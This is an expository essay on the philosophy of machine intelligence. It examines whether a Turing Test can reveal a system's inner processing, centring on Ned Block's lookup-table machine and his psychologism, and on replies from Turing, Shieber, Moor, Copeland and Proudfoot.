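# Can a Turing Test show how a system processes its inputs? Psychologism, behaviourism and the testing of AI

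## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

In the Turing Test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. The judge sees the machine's answers but not how it produces them. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades about whether this matters. It might, because programs that work differently can give the same answers. For example, two programs could each take any date from 1900 to 2099 and return the correct day of the week. One calculates the day from the rules of the calendar, while the other looks it up in a list of all the dates in that range, about 73,000 of them. A judge who sees only the dates and weekdays can't tell which program calculates the answer and which looks it up.

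The judge can type in a date from 2150, which is not on the list. But a programmer can lengthen the list, and the judge will stop asking at some point. The dispute over the Turing Test raises the same problem on a much larger scale, with conversation in place of weekdays and intelligence in place of calculation.

### Turing's test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing thought the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them questions, ideally by teleprinter, and has to decide which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the version most people now have in mind, the interrogator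 has to say which of two hidden players is the machine.

The typing keeps voice and appearance out of the game, and Turing considered it an advantage that the game separates physical from intellectual capacities. Questions can be on almost any subject, and his examples include a chess problem, a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The sample answer to the sum comes after a pause of about thirty seconds and is a hundred too low. Turing explained later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

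Turing also considered what he called "a very strong" objection, that a machine might do something that deserves the name of thinking but is so different from what a person does that it fails the test. He replied that nobody need worry about this if some machine does play the game well. In philosophical terms, passing is a sufficient condition for thinking but not a necessary one. Jack Copeland, in his 2004 introduction to Turing (1950), compares it with breathing, because anyone who breathes spontaneously is alive, but a person can be alive without doing so. Copeland adds that Turing offered a criterion for thinking, not a definition of it, and the text supports him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* gives a weaker reading, on which a machine's ability to hold a conversation with us gives us good grounds to suppose that it has our kind of intelligence. This reading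 allows for a machine that passes without thinking, which is impossible if passing is strictly sufficient.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. These figures are part of his prediction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, though people often mistake them for the pass mark. Anyone who runs the test can change its length and threshold.

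Two years later he described a different test on the radio. The BBC recorded a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson on 10 January 1952, and broadcast it twice that month. In the published version, Turing and Braithwaite (1952), *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a jury replaces the single interrogator. The jury judges "quite a number of times" and is sometimes dealing with a man, so it cannot simply answer "machine" every time. The machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of the jury. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2004), introducing a collection of papers on the test, gives another reason to repeat it. An interrogator who guesses blindly between two players is right half the time, so a single run shows very little, whereas many runs begin to test what the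 machine can do in general.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that Turing said in a broadcast it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance in the game with no questions barred. He again declined to define thinking.

Turing did believe that questions could test whether a fluent performer understood what they were saying. Jefferson had said in a lecture that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions that it feels. In reply, Turing compared the game to a viva voce, an oral examination that tests whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". His imaginary candidate has written a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the candidate says that it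 would not scan. The examiner then suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the candidate objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing allowed that by "easy contrivance" Jefferson might have meant a machine with a recording of someone reading a sonnet and a switch to start it, but he doubted that Jefferson would use the phrase for a machine that could keep up answers like the candidate's.

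Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out a weakness in Turing's test in 1956, in the opening pages of their volume *Automata Studies*. They wrote that one could in principle design a machine with a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses to every possible input, including past history, so that it merely looks up each reply in a "dictionary". Such a machine would satisfy what they took to be Turing's definition of thinking but would not fit our ordinary concept of it. Copeland, who quotes the passage, notes that most writers credit the objection to the philosopher Ned Block, who published a version of it in 1981. Here, a "memorising machine" means a device that answers only by looking up replies stored for every possible conversation up to some length.

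It is unclear whether Turing had an answer to the lookup objection. In the broadcast, Newman said that a routine for analysing every variation in chess would run for thousands of millions of years, and Turing agreed that "all the real technical difficulty" lay in the time required. Proudfoot treats this exchange as a reply to the objection, while Copeland finds only a hint of a reply. Copeland's reading seems safer, because Newman was talking about a search through chess positions and Shannon and McCarthy's book did not appear until four years later.

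### Psychologism and behaviourism

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) defines "intelligent", in the sense at issue in this debate, as something like possessing thought or reason. Even the least able pupil in a class is intelligent in this sense, though a pocket calculator presumably is not. We ordinarily use the word to rank people, and Shieber observes that a father who calls his son intelligent means more than that the boy can think. Turing used "think" and "be intelligent" as if they were synonyms, and most later writers have followed him.

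Behaviourism about intelligence is the view that actual and potential behaviour is enough to settle whether a system is intelligent. A judge sees only the replies to the questions she typed, but potential behaviour includes the replies the system would have given to any other question. A more careful version of the view refers to capacities, which are what a system could do under suitable internal conditions, whether or not it is inclined to. Someone who is paralysed, or who thinks it prudent to pretend to be stupid, still has the capacity for sensible conversation and should still count as intelligent. The view has attracted philosophers who would not call themselves behaviourists about anything else. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who held that a Martian or a robot with all the essential behaviour of a language speaker would have as good a claim as a human being to an implicit knowledge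 of meaning, however different its internal mechanism.

Block opposes this with a doctrine he calls psychologism, on which "whether behavior is intelligent behavior depends on the character of the internal information processing" behind it. (This is not the older doctrine of the same name about the foundations of logic.) In the strong form he gives it, the claim is that two systems could be exactly alike in everything they do, would do and could do in response to any stimulus, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all, because the processing between stimulus and response differs. A behaviourist must deny that such a pair is possible.

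Psychologism holds that some differences in processing affect whether a system is intelligent, and much depends on which ones. Block denies that a machine must work the way we do in order to think. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy, but whose psychology turns out to rest on quite different mechanisms from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny them intelligence for that reason.

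### Kinds of condition on processing

Suppose Block is right that a system must meet some condition on its processing to be intelligent. The possible conditions are of very different kinds, but the example of a memorising machine obscures the differences because such a machine fails all of them.

A *resource condition* limits how much storage or time the processing may use. For example, an examiner might let each student bring one page of notes. She does not restrict what is on the page or how the student uses it, but nobody can fit the answers to every possible question on one page. A storage limit can likewise rule out the memorising machine's enormous table without specifying how a system must process its inputs.

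An *algorithm condition* concerns which procedure the system follows, regardless of the resources it uses. For example, a teacher who wants a problem solved by long division will mark down a pupil who reaches the right quotient by repeated subtraction, even if long division would have taken the same amount of paper and time. The Martian example shows that if the condition for intelligence is an algorithm condition, it cannot be as narrow as "the procedure that people use".

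An *origin condition* concerns whether the replies came from the system's own thinking or from that of its makers or someone else whose words it passes on. A school essay written by the pupil's parent fails such a condition. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, gives the example of the teletype through which the interrogator talks to the human player. It prints sensible replies, but nobody thinks it intelligent, because it is only a conduit for the person at the other end. He holds that a memorising machine is also a conduit, for whoever thought of the stored replies. Turing's recording of a sonnet fails the origin condition for the same reason.

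A system can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. The teletype is small and needs few resources, so it meets any resource condition, but it contributes no thought of its own. The weekday program fits easily on a telephone, but it looks up every answer in its list of 73,000 dates. A proof that a system is compact would therefore not establish which procedure it follows or whose thinking it relays, and those conclusions need separate arguments.

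### What it takes to certify a condition

People disagree about whether a conversation can certify that a machine meets such a condition, partly because they have different standards in mind.

The strictest standard is deductive proof. By this standard, passing the test certifies intelligence only if it would be a contradiction for something unintelligent to pass, so one conceivable counterexample, however far-fetched, defeats the claim. Shieber describes a machine that emits random keystrokes and could, by an astronomically small chance, type plausible replies to every query. Longer or more frequent tests would lower that chance but never to zero, so no finite run of conversations can meet the deductive standard.

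A statistical proof allows a small, stated chance of error. A program that only guesses weekdays has a one in 7^10 chance, or about one in 280 million, of being right on ten dates picked at random, so a judge who sees ten right answers can reject the hypothesis of guessing at that level of risk. The figure does not apply to the program with the list, which gets all ten right every time. Anyone offering a statistical proof must therefore say which alternative it excludes and make some assumption about what that alternative can do. Shieber's argument is of this type. He proposes weakening the standard from logical to statistical proof, with assumptions about what can physically exist, and he considers the change too slight to matter in practice.

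Much ordinary judgement is looser than either. In an *inference to the best explanation*, a judge considers possible explanations of the behaviour and accepts the one that accounts for it best, as a doctor does with a set of symptoms or an examiner with a candidate in a viva. The verdict comes with no error rate, and an explanation that nobody had thought of can overturn it. The philosopher James Moor appears to have something like this in mind when, in Shieber's summary, he treats success in the Turing Test as a convincing source of evidence. The "good grounds" of the Stanford Encyclopedia also fit this kind of inference.

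A memorising machine refutes a deductive claim even though nobody could ever build it. But it may not weaken a statistical claim or an inference to the best explanation, so Block's defenders and Turing's can both be right about the machine while they disagree about the test.

### Whether processing matters and whether behaviour reveals it

The claim that processing matters to intelligence is easily confused with the claim that behaviour cannot reveal the processing. One can accept the first and deny the second, and the whole dispute between Block and Shieber depends on distinguishing them.

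Shieber says that people who reject the Turing Test think of intelligence as like a bad cold. A cold is caused by a germ, so a boy who wants to stay home from school can fake the symptoms without having one. People who accept the test think of intelligence as like fluency in Italian, which nobody can fake through an hour of perfect conversation, because being able to converse like that is what fluency is. The comparison with a cold doesn't show that the test fails, since doctors believe in germs and still diagnose colds from coughs. If intelligence has a hidden cause, the question is how well behaviour indicates its presence. Shieber grants that Block is right in principle about the need for a further condition, but he thinks behaviour is a very good guide.

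If two systems are alike in all their actual and potential behaviour, as Block's definition allows, no behaviour can tell a judge which one she has in front of her. This would refute the position if she might really meet either system, but Block's "could" covers anything conceivable. Copeland objects to the lookup argument for this reason. He says it shows that good play without thought occurs in some possible world, one where a computer can store an astronomically large table and search it in reasonable time, whereas Turing needed his principle to hold only in the actual world. If the unintelligent system cannot exist here, a judge who meets sensible conversation can ignore that possibility. She cannot rule out either of the weekday programs in this way, because both are easy to build. What behaviour can reveal therefore depends partly on how large or improbable a system with the same behaviour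 but different processing would have to be.

The answer also depends on which fact about the processing the judge wants to learn. Turing compared his game to an examination that exposes parroting, so he evidently thought that questions could reveal at least one such fact. But in the same paper he said that observation cannot normally determine whether a computer contains a random element, because a machine that bases its choices on the digits of π would produce a similar effect.

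## Block's argument that inner processing matters

Block wants to refute the strongest form of behaviourism about intelligence. He starts with a crude behaviourist definition of intelligence, repairs the faults he finds, and then describes a machine that satisfies the repaired definition but in his view has no intelligence at all. Without the repairs, a behaviourist could answer the counterexample by writing a better definition.

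### Repairing the behaviourist definition

On the crude definition, a system is intelligent if and only if it passes the Turing Test when somebody gives it the test. This makes the test infallible by definition. If a machine fails because of a loose cable or passes by luck, it makes no sense to ask whether the result was right.

Block's first repair is to identify intelligence with a disposition to pass the test. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a system can likewise be disposed to pass a test it never takes. A particular pass or failure is then evidence about the disposition, which can mislead.

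The definition still depends on a judge, who may be too sharp or too gullible. An expert might recognise an intelligent machine by its machine-like style and fail it. A gullible judge might pass a program as simple as ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to imitate a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If the user mentions her father, it asks what else comes to mind when she thinks of him. If it finds no keyword, it may return to an earlier sentence that contained the word "my". Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. In *The mind as the software of the brain*, Block (1995) describes a 1991 competition in Boston at which he was a referee. A variant of ELIZA, with "whimsical conversation" as its set topic, convinced five of the ten judges that it was human.

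The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this trial was too small to show how an average interrogator would do. That is a fair defence of Turing's test, but not of the behaviourist definition, because whether a machine thinks should not depend on how easily people are fooled. A behaviourist also can't require the judge to be good at thinking, because that puts a mental term back into the definition.

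Block therefore removes the judge. For the sake of argument, he assumes that the behaviourist can define a "sensible" reply without using mental terms, although he doubts that anyone could. Conversational intelligence then becomes the disposition to give a "sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of verbal stimuli, "whatever they may be". This definition does not depend on anyone thinking of a clever question, because the system must be disposed to reply sensibly to everything that anyone might have typed.

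Block checks the new definition against three standard objections to behaviourism about states such as pain and desire.

- **Other mental states.** Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that a desire produces behaviour only in combination with other mental states. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will take the one you offer only if she believes that it is ice cream and not axle grease, and only if she has no stronger reason to refuse. A behaviourist therefore can't say what she is disposed to do without mentioning her beliefs and her other desires.
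- **Perfect actors.** Hilary Putnam imagined "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. One can equally imagine people who always act as if they were in pain and feel nothing.
- **Paralysis.** People who are paralysed, or brains kept alive in vats, can be in pain without being able to wince.

These objections show that a system can be intelligent without being disposed to reply sensibly. A machine might, for instance, believe that it is safer to seem stupid. But they don't show that an unintelligent system could be disposed to reply sensibly. A person who feels no pain can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how anything without intelligence could pretend perfectly to be intelligent in any possible conversation. Since Turing claimed only that passing the test is sufficient for thinking, the standard objections don't refute his claim.

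Block's last repair replaces the disposition with a capacity. One can describe a disposition, roughly, as a list of conditionals such as "given this input, the system produces that output". For a capacity, the conditionals also mention internal states, as in "if the system is in this state and receives this input, it produces that output". The remaining cases, people who are paralysed and the machine that plays stupid, therefore still qualify as intelligent. A behaviourist can describe the internal states in physiological terms and so avoid mentioning beliefs. But he can't allow just any change inside the system. Block remarks in a footnote that even if surgeons in some possible world have given Jimmy Carter a womb, that does not mean he has the capacity to bear children.

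On the final definition, conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any verbal stimuli. Block calls this the "neo-Turing Test conception" of intelligence. Some behaviourists will think that any mention of internal states concedes too much. Block doesn't mind, because he aims to show that behaviourism fails even with this concession.

### The machine

Suppose that the test lasts an hour. People can type only so fast and a keyboard has a limited number of keys, so there are only finitely many strings of sentences that anyone could type in that time. Block imagines a large and clever team of programmers who go through all of these strings and keep each one that reads as a conversation in which the machine's half makes sense. The judge's half can be gibberish, and if the judge asks the machine to talk nonsense, nonsense counts as a sensible reply. To make the replies convincing,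 the programmers might write what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. The machine does not need to know this week's news, since an intelligent castaway would not know it either.

The string-searching machine keeps all these conversations in a list and works as follows:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds every string that begins with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
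3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds every string that begins with A, B and C in that order, picks one at random and prints its fourth sentence.
5. The machine and the judge continue in this way until the hour is up.

Listing each string in full wastes a lot of storage, because vast numbers of strings share the same opening. The tree-searching machine stores each opening once. Its programmers write one reply to every possible first remark. Under each reply they list everything the judge could type next, with one reply to each of those, and so on. Any conversation is a path from the top of the tree to the bottom.

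In a small invented example of a conversation tree, the judge has two turns, and on each she can type only "Do you like tea?" or "Why?"

| What the judge has typed so far | Stored reply |
|---|---|
| "Do you like tea?" | "Only with lemon." |
| "Why?" | "Why what? You haven't asked me anything yet." |
| "Do you like tea?", then "Do you like tea?" | "You just asked me that." |
| "Do you like tea?", then "Why?" | "Milk reminds me of school." |
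| "Why?", then "Do you like tea?" | "Yes, with lemon. Was that your question?" |
| "Why?", then "Why?" | "You sound like my grandson." |

If the judge begins with "Do you like tea?", the machine compares the letters with its two opening entries, finds the match and prints "Only with lemon." If she then types "Why?", it searches only the two entries below that point and prints the reply about milk. The machine has only kept its place in the tree, though it seems to remember the subject and to know that she is asking about the lemon. The person who wrote the tree worked out what "Why?" would mean at each point. A third turn would add eight more replies, making fourteen, and a tree for ordinary English would be unimaginably large.

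A person with a good enough memory could do the machine's job. Block mentions someone who understands only English but memorises sensible replies in Chinese. This person has beliefs and wants to impress people, so he is intelligent in the sense that matters here, even though his Chinese conversation isn't evidence of it. To refute the definition, Block needs something that converses well but has no thoughts at all, and he thinks the machine qualifies.

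Block's machine could do more than type. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many such series are possible in a given time, so programmers could in principle list them all and store a suitable movement for each. A robot built this way would behave as intelligently as a person in every situation. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, gives a version in which a computer takes over the work of a human brain. It looks up each pattern of signals from the senses in a spreadsheet, sends the matching signals to the muscles and opens the next sheet. Pelczar uses the example to separate theories on which such a system has a mind from those on which it doesn't, and he defends one of the first kind.

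### The argument in steps

Block's own verdict is that his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". His argument from there to psychologism has seven steps:

1. *A memorising machine is logically possible.* This needs a finite number of possible conversations, and it needs the assumption that whatever we can describe without contradiction is possible.
2. *The machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever the judge types.* This needs a limit on the length of the test and programmers who make no mistakes.
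3. *The machine is not intelligent.* This needs readers to agree about the case once they know how the machine works, but it doesn't need a theory of intelligence.
4. *So the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence.* This follows from the first three steps.
5. *Some intelligent being could have exactly the same behavioural capacities as a memorising machine.* This needs a table that matches a particular being's responses, and not just any table of sensible ones.
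6. *The difference in intelligence between the two comes from a difference in processing.* This needs some reason to set aside other differences, such as who thought of the replies.
7. *So psychologism is true.*

The first four steps are enough to refute the capacity definition, and they have been very influential. Shieber calls it "philosophical conventional wisdom" that passing the Turing Test is not sufficient for intelligence. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the machine, however inefficient, does process information, and that this together with its behaviour might justify crediting it with some intelligence. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine has no intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its processing.

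Psychologism, as Block defines it, also requires two systems with exactly the same behaviour. Block admits that he has not quite shown this, because a machine can reply sensibly without replying as any real person would. He suggests that the programmers could use a psychological theory to work out exactly what Aunt Bertha would say. The machine would then match her perfectly for an hour, but after that it would run out of replies while she could carry on. To match everything she could do, its table would have to cover every conversation she could ever have. Block regards this gap as unimportant. It does not affect his refutation of the definition, but his argument for psychologism relies on the larger machine, whose table covers a whole life.

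In a footnote to the 1995 chapter, Block adds that if he is right about the same example, two systems can differ mentally without differing in behaviour. Many philosophers who reject behaviourism, including Donald Davidson, had denied that this is possible.

### What the machine lacks

Block counts his imaginary Martians as intelligent although their minds work differently from ours, and he explains the difference with an example from engineering. Someone who wants a machine to draw inferences from English sentences could write rules that apply to the English directly, or have the machine translate each sentence into a logical notation first. Translating makes the rules simpler but adds the work of translation. Martian and human minds might differ as if their designers had made many such choices differently.

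Block can deny that the memorising machine is intelligent and still call the Martians intelligent, because he rules out only one way of producing replies and doesn't require any particular way. He explained in 1995 that he objects to the machine because it processes information unintelligently, not because it does so differently from us.

Block says the machine lacks the "richness" of intelligent processing, which he suggests may involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He says he wishes he could say more, but he defends himself with the example of a definition of life that implies that paper clips are alive, which anyone can reject without having a better definition to offer.

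The defence works for a counterexample, but it leaves psychologism with little content. It rules out pure lookup and gives no other way to judge whether a real machine's processing is rich enough for intelligence. Block doesn't expect a clear boundary either, since he also describes machines that simulate a person without looking anything up, and he suspects that these are unintelligent too.

Some of Block's remarks suggest a different diagnosis, that the machine is unintelligent because its replies come from somebody else. He writes that all the intelligence it shows is that of its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one programmer can truthfully say of another, "Jones thought of that". But Block denies that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its designers. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as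 ours is our own even though our parents worked hard to produce it.

Block also compares the machine with a two-way radio. With an intelligent person at the other end, the radio gives sensible replies to whatever one says. But it has no capacity to do so by itself, because that person must hear each question and think of an answer. The memorising machine needs no such help, because its programmers never see what the judge types and could all have died before the test began. The capacity definition therefore already excludes the radio but still counts the machine as intelligent.

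In a footnote, Block imagines a memorising machine that came into existence through a cosmic accident. Nobody thought of its replies, so they don't echo anyone's intelligence. Block says this machine would be just as unintelligent as the one the programmers built, because its information processing is still "of the most elementary sort". On his view, the original machine is unintelligent because it only looks up its replies, not because they echo the programmers' intelligence.

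In his 1995 chapter, Block imagines that particles in a swamp come together by chance and form an exact duplicate of your brain. He thinks the duplicate is arguably intelligent, because it has many of the same capacities as your brain and could solve an arithmetic problem if somebody connected it to suitable inputs and outputs. He doubts that its thoughts would be about anything, since it has had no contact with the world. The swamp brain and the accidental table both arose by chance, without a designer, so if one is intelligent and the other is not, the reason must lie in how they work.

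In the same passage, however, Block says that a system is intelligent because of what it has the capacity to do, and the table can produce every typed reply that the swamp brain can. He is consistent only because he means the capacities to solve problems, figure things out and make decisions, and he acknowledges that these are mental terms. In his sense, the table can print the solution to a problem without being able to solve it. A behaviourist may doubt that solving a problem differs from reliably printing its solution, and the swamp example gives no argument that it does.

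### Whether Block changes the meaning of "intelligent"

We normally judge people's intelligence by what they say and do, so Block might seem to be just recommending a new use of the word "intelligence" that adds a condition about inner processing.

Block replies with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, waits for the answer, copies that back onto the first board, and keeps relaying moves this way. He seems to be a genius until we find out what he is doing and that he got the idea from a comic book. We then stop calling him a genius without giving "intelligent" a new meaning, because the ordinary concept already allows that a performance can mislead us about the performer.

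This is a convincing account of how we use the word, but it shows only that performance can mislead us, and Block needs to show that capacity can too. Jones can't play brilliant chess, since he would soon lose to a single grandmaster if he had nobody to copy from. A behaviourist can therefore explain our change of mind by saying that Jones never had the capacity he seemed to have. That explanation doesn't work for the memorising machine, which does have the relevant capacity.

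Block adds an argument from Putnam's account of words for natural kinds. A lump of pyrite may look like gold, but a chemist who denies that it is gold is not changing the meaning of "gold". If "intelligence" works the same way, a system could have all the outward signs of intelligence and still not be intelligent.

This argument is hard to reconcile with the Martian example, which suggests that there may be no single natural kind of processing behind all intelligent behaviour. If there isn't, a system's failure to belong to our kind can't disqualify it. Block answers that he relies on how the machine differs from us, not on the mere fact that it does. He adds in a footnote that some descriptions are minimal requirements for a word to apply at all. Moses might have been an Egyptian fig merchant, but he could not have been a brick, and Block thinks that a string-searcher is likewise too far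 from anything we could call intelligent. The argument then depends once more on the judgement that lookup is too simple, rather than on the theory of natural kinds.

An opponent may ask what Block would say if human beings turned out to be string-searchers. Block admits that he isn't sure, but he compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" One can answer such a question while still believing that the supposition is false. Block also thinks the evidence that we aren't string-searchers is overwhelming, since nobody could seriously suppose that someone recorded our replies to his arguments long ago and put them in our heads.

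### Whether it matters that the machine is impossible

Because of combinatorial explosion, the machine would need more strings for an hour's conversation than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that he needs only logical possibility. The capacity definition is meant to analyse the concept of intelligence, so it must hold in every possible world. If it were correct, Block argued in 1995, even a universe with quite different laws of physics should contain as many unintelligent test-passers as married bachelors, "namely zero". This reply is decisive against a definition for anyone who agrees that the machine is conceivable and unintelligent. A behaviourist could add a clause that forbids combinatorially explosive processing, but that would concede that processing matters.

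Block objects to treating the claim that only intelligent things have the capacity to reply sensibly as a background principle of psychology, which, unlike a definition, would not have to hold in every conceivable world. He complains that nobody has given any reason to think such a principle would be useful to psychologists. He also argues that the laws that rule out the memorising machine belong to physics, since they limit how much information fits into a given space and how fast it can travel. If gravity obeyed an inverse cube law, people might still think exactly as they do now. People with our psychology could therefore live in a world that also contained memorising machines, so the claim can't be a law of human psychology.

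In a footnote, Block considers a weaker claim, that laws of nature guarantee that this capacity and intelligence always go together. He thinks this would need an explanation, perhaps that intelligence requires a certain cognitive structure, which also produces the capacity. In that case, he says, we should identify intelligence with the structure rather than the capacity. He may well be right, but a defender of the test can accept this, because if the capacity and intelligence always go together, the capacity is still a perfect sign of intelligence.

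This is close to Copeland's point that Turing needed his principle to hold only in the actual world. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such reasoning has a gap, because even if the laws of nature rule out the enormous table, there might be other physically possible ways to simulate intelligence without having it.

Block argued in 1981 that some version of the machine might be physically possible, not just logically possible. If matter were infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, there need be no limit to how much information could fit into a space the size of a human head. He also proposed more practical ways to reduce the storage it would need. The judge could be restricted to Basic English, which has 850 words, and the strings could be stored as a tree, which takes up much less room than a list. The machine need not be perfect either, since real people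 misread sentences, get bored, ramble and complain about the test. A hybrid with a fairly small number of trees and a set of tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people.

This is the weakest part of the reply. Infinitely divisible matter is pure speculation, and Block gives no estimate of how much storage the other methods would save. He concedes that they only postpone the explosion, and hopes they postpone it long enough for a human conversation. A hybrid that relied on these methods would also no longer only look up replies, so showing that it lacked intelligence would take a separate argument. By 1995 Block describes the machine as "only logically possible, not physically possible". His argument against the definition survives this change, but he can no longer use the machine against Copeland's reading of Turing.

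### Whether a longer test would catch the machine

The programmers have to know how long the test will last to build a big enough table, so one objection is that the judge could choose the length at random. Block replies that human beings have limits too. Nobody could pass a Turing Test that lasted five hundred years, so if intelligence required being able to pass tests of any length, no human being would be intelligent. Even if medicine abolished ageing, people would still die in accidents, and programmers could make a table big enough for a test as long as the median lifespan.

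The objector can answer that the limits are of different kinds. A person stops because of death, boredom or a full memory. Without such limits she could go on for ever, just as linguists say that we can in principle understand sentences of any length, but the table would still run out. Block concedes this, but he says that anyone who relies on it has given up behaviourism. Deciding which limits to set aside requires distinguishing the mechanisms of language from those of memory and motivation, and that requires a theory of what goes on inside.

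Block's reply is strong against a behaviourist definition, but it has less force against the use of a test, because a judge can keep asking questions without a theory of mental mechanisms. A lookup table built for a one-hour conversation has no replies for the second hour, and the judge need not say in advance when she will stop. A bigger table is logically possible for any length she chooses, but Block's reply doesn't address whether it could physically fit in the room with her.

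Block tries once more to give the machine an unlimited capacity. The programmers might keep adding to the strings during the conversation, so that the tape never runs out. He stresses that they still would not see what the judge types, unlike the small person in an old fraud who hid inside the machine, listened to the questions and made up the answers.

It is hard to see how the programmers could remain ignorant of the conversation. Block notes that the machine would grow for ever unless they could discard the branches that the conversation has passed by. But each branch they keep contains everything the judge has said so far, so they could read the conversation there, and the machine would begin to resemble the two-way radio. If they keep every branch, they can't tell which conversation is taking place, but they have to write replies for an exponentially growing number that never do. Block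 avoids this problem by supposing that the new strings come into existence by themselves, without any programmers, which is logically possible and therefore enough for an objection to a definition.

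## Views on which the test needs no inner condition

Block's machine is a counterexample to a definition of intelligence, so it does not refute someone who uses the Turing Test without defining intelligence by it. Some of his critics accept his point about the concept of intelligence but argue that a judge can still rely on the test as it stands. Others dispute his explanation of why the machine is unintelligent, or deny that he has shown it to be unintelligent.

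### Passing as evidence

The philosopher James Moor argued in 1976 that passing the test is inductive evidence of intelligence, not part of its definition. He still defended this view in *The status and future of the Turing test* (2001), although he thought that the 2000 Loebner Prize contest, a Turing Test competition, had disconfirmed Turing's prediction about five-minute conversations. According to Moor, if a machine passed a rigorous test, we would have "sufficient good evidence to infer that the machine was intelligent".

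Evidence of this kind can be outweighed. If a machine talks brilliantly in one game and talks nonsense in the next ten, the judge can change her mind. She can also change it if someone opens the machine and finds a lookup table, so Moor doesn't have to call Block's machine intelligent. He can even accept psychologism. Proudfoot's *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes a passage from Moor's 1976 paper in which he takes the test to bear on a hypothesis about the machine's "inner information processes". He thinks the judge doesn't need to inspect those processes, because good conversation is reason enough to believe that they are of the right kind.

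Douglas Stalker replied in 1978 that thinking is not the best explanation of a computer's success. We can explain what a computer does by its program, its circuits and its input, without mentioning thoughts. If this explanation accounts for every reply, we have no reason to add that the machine thinks.

Moor answered that a mechanical explanation need not exclude a mental one. A chess program may move its queen because of the currents in a chip, because of a line in its code, and because the queen was under attack, and all three explanations can be true at once. If neuroscientists could one day explain every human remark by the firing of neurons, Stalker's reasoning would also imply that people don't think.

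Moor is right that explanations at different levels need not compete, but explanations at the same level can. A teacher who discovers that a pupil copied an answer stops believing that the pupil worked it out. In the same way, if we learn that a program looked up its reply, we have reason to reject the explanation that it worked the reply out. Learning only that a computer follows a program gives us no such reason, since a computer that worked out its replies would also be following a program. Stalker's objection therefore works against any program that we know to be a lookup table, but not against computers in general.

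The main difficulty for Moor is that the judge doesn't know what kind of program she is talking to. To infer intelligence from conversation, she needs some idea of how likely a machine is to converse well by a shortcut. She has a lifetime of experience with people, who are built like her, but no such experience with machines, whose makers may have designed them specifically to pass the test.

Proudfoot makes a different objection to Moor's reading, that we learn from it only that success in the game indicates intelligence. She thinks Turing wanted to say something about the nature of intelligence. Her main evidence is *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he wrote for the National Physical Laboratory in 1948. It describes an early version of the game, played with chess moves. One poor player, C, sits in a room and plays against either another poor player, A, or a "paper machine", a chess program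 that a person works through with pencil and paper. Turing wrote that C might find it quite difficult to tell which he was playing, and reported having done an experiment of this sort.

In the same passage Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". He said that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, he said, we have little temptation to imagine intelligence, so one person might consider it intelligent while another, who had found out its rules, would not. Proudfoot concludes that for Turing a machine's intelligence depends partly on how we respond to it, a view her later work calls response-dependence. If she is right, there is no observer-independent fact about a machine's intelligence for Moor's evidence to support, and it is a mistake to search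 for the right inner process.

But Turing's remark is about when we *regard* something as intelligent. A doctor's training affects which patients he regards as ill, but not whether they are ill. The man who has found out the rules also raises a problem for Proudfoot. He is in the same position as Block's readers, who lose any temptation to call the machine intelligent once they know about the table. Proudfoot treats the interrogator's response in an unrestricted game as decisive, so she would need to explain why a response made in ignorance of the rules should count for more than one made by somebody who knows them.

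### A claim about the actual world

Copeland's point that Turing's claim needed to be true only in the actual world doesn't depend on Proudfoot's account of intelligence. In a 2009 article, Copeland and Proudfoot wrote that Block's argument rests on "the interpretive mistake of taking Turing to have proposed a definition". The reply that Copeland finds hinted at in the 1952 broadcast is that nobody has the storage to build the lookup machine, and that if somebody did build one, it would take years rather than minutes to answer a question.

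In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) quotes the 2009 article and is unpersuaded. He agrees that Turing was not defining thinking, but says he doesn't see what difference the possible worlds make.

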